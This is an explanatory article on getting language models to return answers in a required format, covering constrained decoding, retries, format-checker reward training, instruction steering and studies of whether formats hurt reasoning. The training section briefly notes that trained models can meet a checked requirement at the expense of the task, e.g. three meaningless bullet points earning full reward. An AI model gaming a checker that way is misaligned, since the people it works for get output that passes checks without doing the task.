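Constrained decoding prevents the model from breaking a format. The developer describes the permitted output, often with a JSON schema, and the software turns the description into rules about which tokens may come next. At every step it sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, scales up the others so that they add up to 100%, and picks from what remains:

new probability = old probability / Z

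Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

Suppose the only permitted replies to the Canberra question are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", each a single token followed immediately by the end-of-turn token. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token.

| First token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| The | 50% | 0% |
| Canberra | 24% | 80% |
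| Sure | 20% | 0% |
| Sydney | 4% | 13.3% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 6.7% |

The three cities have a total probability of 30%, so Z is 0.3 and the new probability of "Canberra" is 0.24 / 0.3, or 80%. The model can no longer write a preamble or a closing offer. If the software always takes the most probable token, it will now return "Canberra" every time.

If the software picks at random, masking can also produce more wrong answers. Suppose that replies starting with "The" or "Sure" would have named Canberra 98% of the time. Masking would then raise the score from 24% to 80% under strict scoring, which counts only replies that are exactly "Canberra", but lower it from 92.6% to 80% under lenient scoring, which counts any reply containing the right answer.

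Constrained decoding can still produce output that doesn't fit the required format, and it can add delay and expense. Anthropic promises in *Structured outputs* that replies will be valid JSON matching the schema, but a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete. The model may also capitalise a label differently from the developer's list, so Anthropic advises ignoring capitals when comparing labels. The first request with a new schema takes longer while the software prepares the rules, which it keeps for 24 hours after their last use. Anthropic also adds a description of the format to the prompt, and the developer pays for those tokens.

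The guarantee covers the structure, not what the model writes inside it. If the schema allows any text in the `capital` field, this output is valid:

`{"capital": "Sure! Canberra. Let me know if you need anything else!"}`

A parser accepts filler inside a correctly formatted field, so the filler may end up in a database without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* gives an invented help-desk conversation in which Claude follows the required format but includes pleasantries in the answer fields. The answer about working from home opens with "Great question!", and the one about a forgotten password ends by offering further assistance. Such pleasantries may suit a help desk, but they would be unwanted in a table of capitals.

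A maximum length would exclude many pleasantries, but Anthropic doesn't support length limits on text fields. Most of its programming tools remove the limit from the schema, mention it in the field's description, and leave any check until after the reply. A list of permitted values works better when the developer knows every possible answer, as with capitals or the labels "green" and "red". A summary or product description needs a free-text field, so the developer still has to tell the model what to put in it.

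In its guides to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic lists JSON output among the differences from earlier models. The change affects reasoning tasks on Sonnet 5.5 and requests that also include the developer's own tools on Haiku 5.5. Developers who move to either model should therefore retest their existing JSON prompts.

### Removing extra text afterwards

Stripping is the only one of these methods that doesn't change what the model writes, so it can't make the model write a worse answer. But it saves no time or money, because the model has already written the filler. It can also leave filler behind, since a rule that deletes "Sure, here it is:" will miss "Of course! The answer is below."

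A broad rule for removing opening pleasantries can delete the answer itself. If a user asks for an English translation of the French "Bien sûr !", the right reply may be "Sure!", and the rule would leave nothing. It is safer to have the model put its answer in tags, as in `<answer>Sure!</answer>`, and have the program keep only the text between them. The model may omit the tags, but the program can detect that and retry the request.

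Retrying works well if failures are independent. If 3% of replies have the wrong format, three attempts in a row will all fail only about 0.003% of the time (0.03³), and retrying raises the average number of attempts by only about 3%. In practice, Dong and colleagues found that failures cluster on particular prompts. A prompt that fails 90% of the time will still fail three times in a row 73% of the time, so rewording it is a better fix than retrying.

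### Training with a format checker

Developers can also train models to follow such requests more reliably. They use a program to check whether each reply meets the stated requirements, and base the reward on the result instead of on which reply people prefer. The Allen Institute for AI used this method for Tülu 3 in 2024, with programs that checked requirements like those in IFEval.

In *AM-Thinking-v1*, Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe a particularly strict version. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model using IFEval's own checker, giving a reply a reward of 1 if it met every requirement in the prompt and 0 otherwise. They chose strict scoring because it is more rigorous than loose scoring, which can delete the first line of a reply before checking it. Under loose scoring, a reply that opened with "Sure, here it is:" on its own line could get the full reward, so training would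 not discourage the phrase.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. If four of the replies are just "Canberra" and the others start with "Sure!", the average reward is 0.25 and training favours the four. If all 16 start with "Sure!", they all get zero, so the model has no difference to learn from. A very strong habit can therefore persist through this training unless the model occasionally breaks it by chance or the developers first weaken it with example conversations.

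The reward also depends only on what the program checks. In one prompt that Ji and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for stress-management tips in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. A useful 80-word reply ending in "Hope this helps!" would get the full reward, but so would three meaningless bullet points. The useful reply would get no reward if another sentence of pleasantries took it past the word limit.

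Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, found in 2025 that training on a wider variety of requirements helped models meet kinds they hadn't been trained on. But the trained models could also meet a requirement at the expense of the task. Ji and colleagues mixed their 5,000 instruction-following prompts with 15,000 general chat prompts, and used a reward model to score the replies to the chat prompts for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. This encourages useful replies to some extent, though the same kind of reward model may also favour longer or friendlier ones.

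### Making an instruction stronger

Developers would often like to strengthen an instruction without rewriting it. *DIAL* (2026) describes a way to do this with a number, α, that sets how closely the model follows an instruction. The method compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction and combines them:

new probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) · (probability with the instruction)^α

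Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction's effect, and higher values exaggerate it. For a choice between two options, the formula mixes the log-odds with and without the instruction. In the earlier invented example, an instruction lowered the log-odds of a closing offer from +1 to −3.5. The table shows what other values of α would do.

| α | Log-odds of the offer | Probability |
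|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 22% |
| 1 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | −5.75 | 0.3% |
| 2 | −8 | 0.03% |

Calculating this directly requires running the model twice for every token. The researchers instead trained a small add-on network to approximate the combined predictions by adjusting the model's internal activity. In their main test on Gemma 2 9B, the model ran at 96% to 99% of its normal output speed with the add-on, compared with 41% to 86% with the direct calculation.

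They then used IFEval to test the add-on with six models. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model met every requirement under strict scoring. The prompt included the instruction in all three columns.

| Model | Prompt only | With DIAL, α = 1 | With DIAL, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 71.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 71.2% |
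| Phi-4 14B | 61.7% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 83.4% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 53.4% | 65.1% | 66.4% |

At α = 1, five of the six models improved, but at α = 2, three of them did worse than with the prompt alone. Very high values of α can make replies less coherent. With Qwen2.5 at α = 2, the add-on helped with requirements about particular words or positions but hurt with those about the whole reply, such as its length or format. A request for a bare answer concerns the whole reply, so the add-on may hurt there too.

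The training data contained 376 of IFEval's 541 requests, but not the instructions paired with them. Gains were similar on the remaining requests, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers didn't measure pleasantries separately. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, which people who use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet don't have.

### The word limit in Claude Code

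In April 2026, Anthropic shortened the replies of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that this had made the agent's work worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. On 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The line also allowed at most 25 words between tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a test.

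Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the word limits. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. In one test, the word limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April, four days after introducing them.

The drop appeared in only one evaluation, and Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. The line also can't have caused the complaints from before 16 April, which Anthropic traced to a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning. It had fixed both by 10 April.

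Anthropic doesn't explain why the limits did harm. One plausible reason is that an agent's remarks between actions help the agent as well as the user. If the model writes that a test failed because of a missing file, it can read that note before deciding what to do next. With a 25-word limit, it may leave the note out. Because the limit applied to all text, the model could also have met it by dropping useful notes and keeping filler such as "Great, that worked!" An instruction to omit greetings and praise would have been less risky, though it would also have saved fewer words.

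### Whether a required format makes reasoning worse

A model without a separate place to reason has to work out a hard problem in its reply, because it predicts each step from the text it has already written. A request for only the final number may remove the calculation that leads to it, along with filler such as "Sure!" that the model doesn't need.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary prose replies with several ways of requiring a format, the strictest of which forced the model to output JSON. They concluded that strict formats can hurt reasoning but help with classification. On medical diagnosis questions, for example, this JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. When the researchers let models answer in prose and then had the answers converted to the required format, most models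 did about as well as they had in prose alone.

dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software and so has an interest in the outcome, published a rebuttal that year arguing that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained replies was unfair. If the prompts also differ, a lower score could come from their wording rather than from blocking tokens.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of constrained decoding. They gave ten models maths, science, logic and writing tasks and asked for replies in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (a notation for documents with mathematics). They tested the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. In the six open models, asking for a format lowered average accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6 points.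 Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it even without constrained decoding.

Having to fill in a format probably turns some correct answers into wrong ones by changing how models reason. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the same model's free-form replies, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that the format makes models skip useful steps.

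Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. But when constrained decoding enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, and it sometimes wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. The output was valid XML, so a parser would have accepted it. The model had no such problem with JSON, perhaps because its training had concentrated on that format.

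Requiring a set output format may harm very small models more than larger ones. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the required structure can take up a substantial part of its ability, and that the main danger is a wrong answer in a valid format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They proved that blocking invalid tokens can't reduce the chance of producing the correct answer in the correct format, as long as the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. The proof uses the masking formula from above. If the correct answer has n tokens, its new probability is

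P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. In the Canberra example, it rose from 24% to 80%. In the proof, a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, so the result is consistent with the fall from 92.6% to 80% under lenient scoring. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which can help or hurt.

The experiments used puzzles such as joining the last letters of "Ada Alan Grace Kurt" to make "anet". The table shows the accuracy of six models. In the last two columns, the model reasoned freely, and a second model then converted the result into JSON.

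| Model | Reasoning inside constrained JSON | Free reasoning, unconstrained JSON | Free reasoning, constrained JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.4% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 71.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.0% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

When the reasoning was the same, the constraint added 1.1 to 2.7 points. It also required exactly four letters, which gave the software a useful clue about the answer. Where the model reasoned made a larger difference. Four of the six models did much better when they reasoned freely first, although results for reasoning inside JSON varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

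The two 2026 papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the prompt mattered more than blocking tokens. They differ on whether blocking helps or hurts slightly, and much of that difference comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for an answer that the program couldn't extract, while Lee and colleagues looked for the answer in other ways when they couldn't parse a reply.

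On that lenient measure, constrained decoding lowered the open models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7% but raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. If accuracy and valid format were unrelated, the share of replies that were both correct and in a valid format would have risen from about 32% to about 51%, which would make the loss of accuracy worthwhile for a developer whose program rejects invalid output.

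Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request, accuracy improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and got worse in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. The extra request takes more time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that added fewer than 15 tokens. The model reasons freely until it is about to end its turn, and the software then makes it write the answer as JSON.

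### Models with a separate place to reason

Many current models reason in a separate channel before they reply. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking" blocks ahead of the response, and Claude uses that reasoning to write the final answer. The answer can then be a single word even if the model needed several hundred to work it out. This makes asking for only the answer much less risky, because the model can still work through the problem before it replies.

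In tests by Lee and colleagues, turning on this kind of reasoning improved the formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points, but made them worse in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. In writing tasks, asking for LaTeX still lowered the quality of the text even with reasoning on. The text was still worse after the researchers removed the LaTeX markup, so the judge wasn't just reacting to the formatting.

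Asking for a short answer may do little to reduce hidden reasoning, and the developer still pays for the reasoning tokens and waits while the model writes them. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 still reasoned first at medium or higher effort, even when told to reply straight away, so it recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

A program that takes the first block of Claude's output as the answer may get the reasoning instead, so Anthropic advises choosing blocks by type rather than position. When thinking is off, a developer can ask the model to work through the problem in its reply and put the result between answer tags, though some newer models may decline to write out their reasoning this way.

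The order of the fields also matters if a developer wants a short explanation before the answer. Anthropic's structured outputs put required fields before optional ones. If the answer is required and the explanation is optional, the model writes the answer first, and the explanation comes too late to improve it. Marking both as required keeps them in the order the developer chose.
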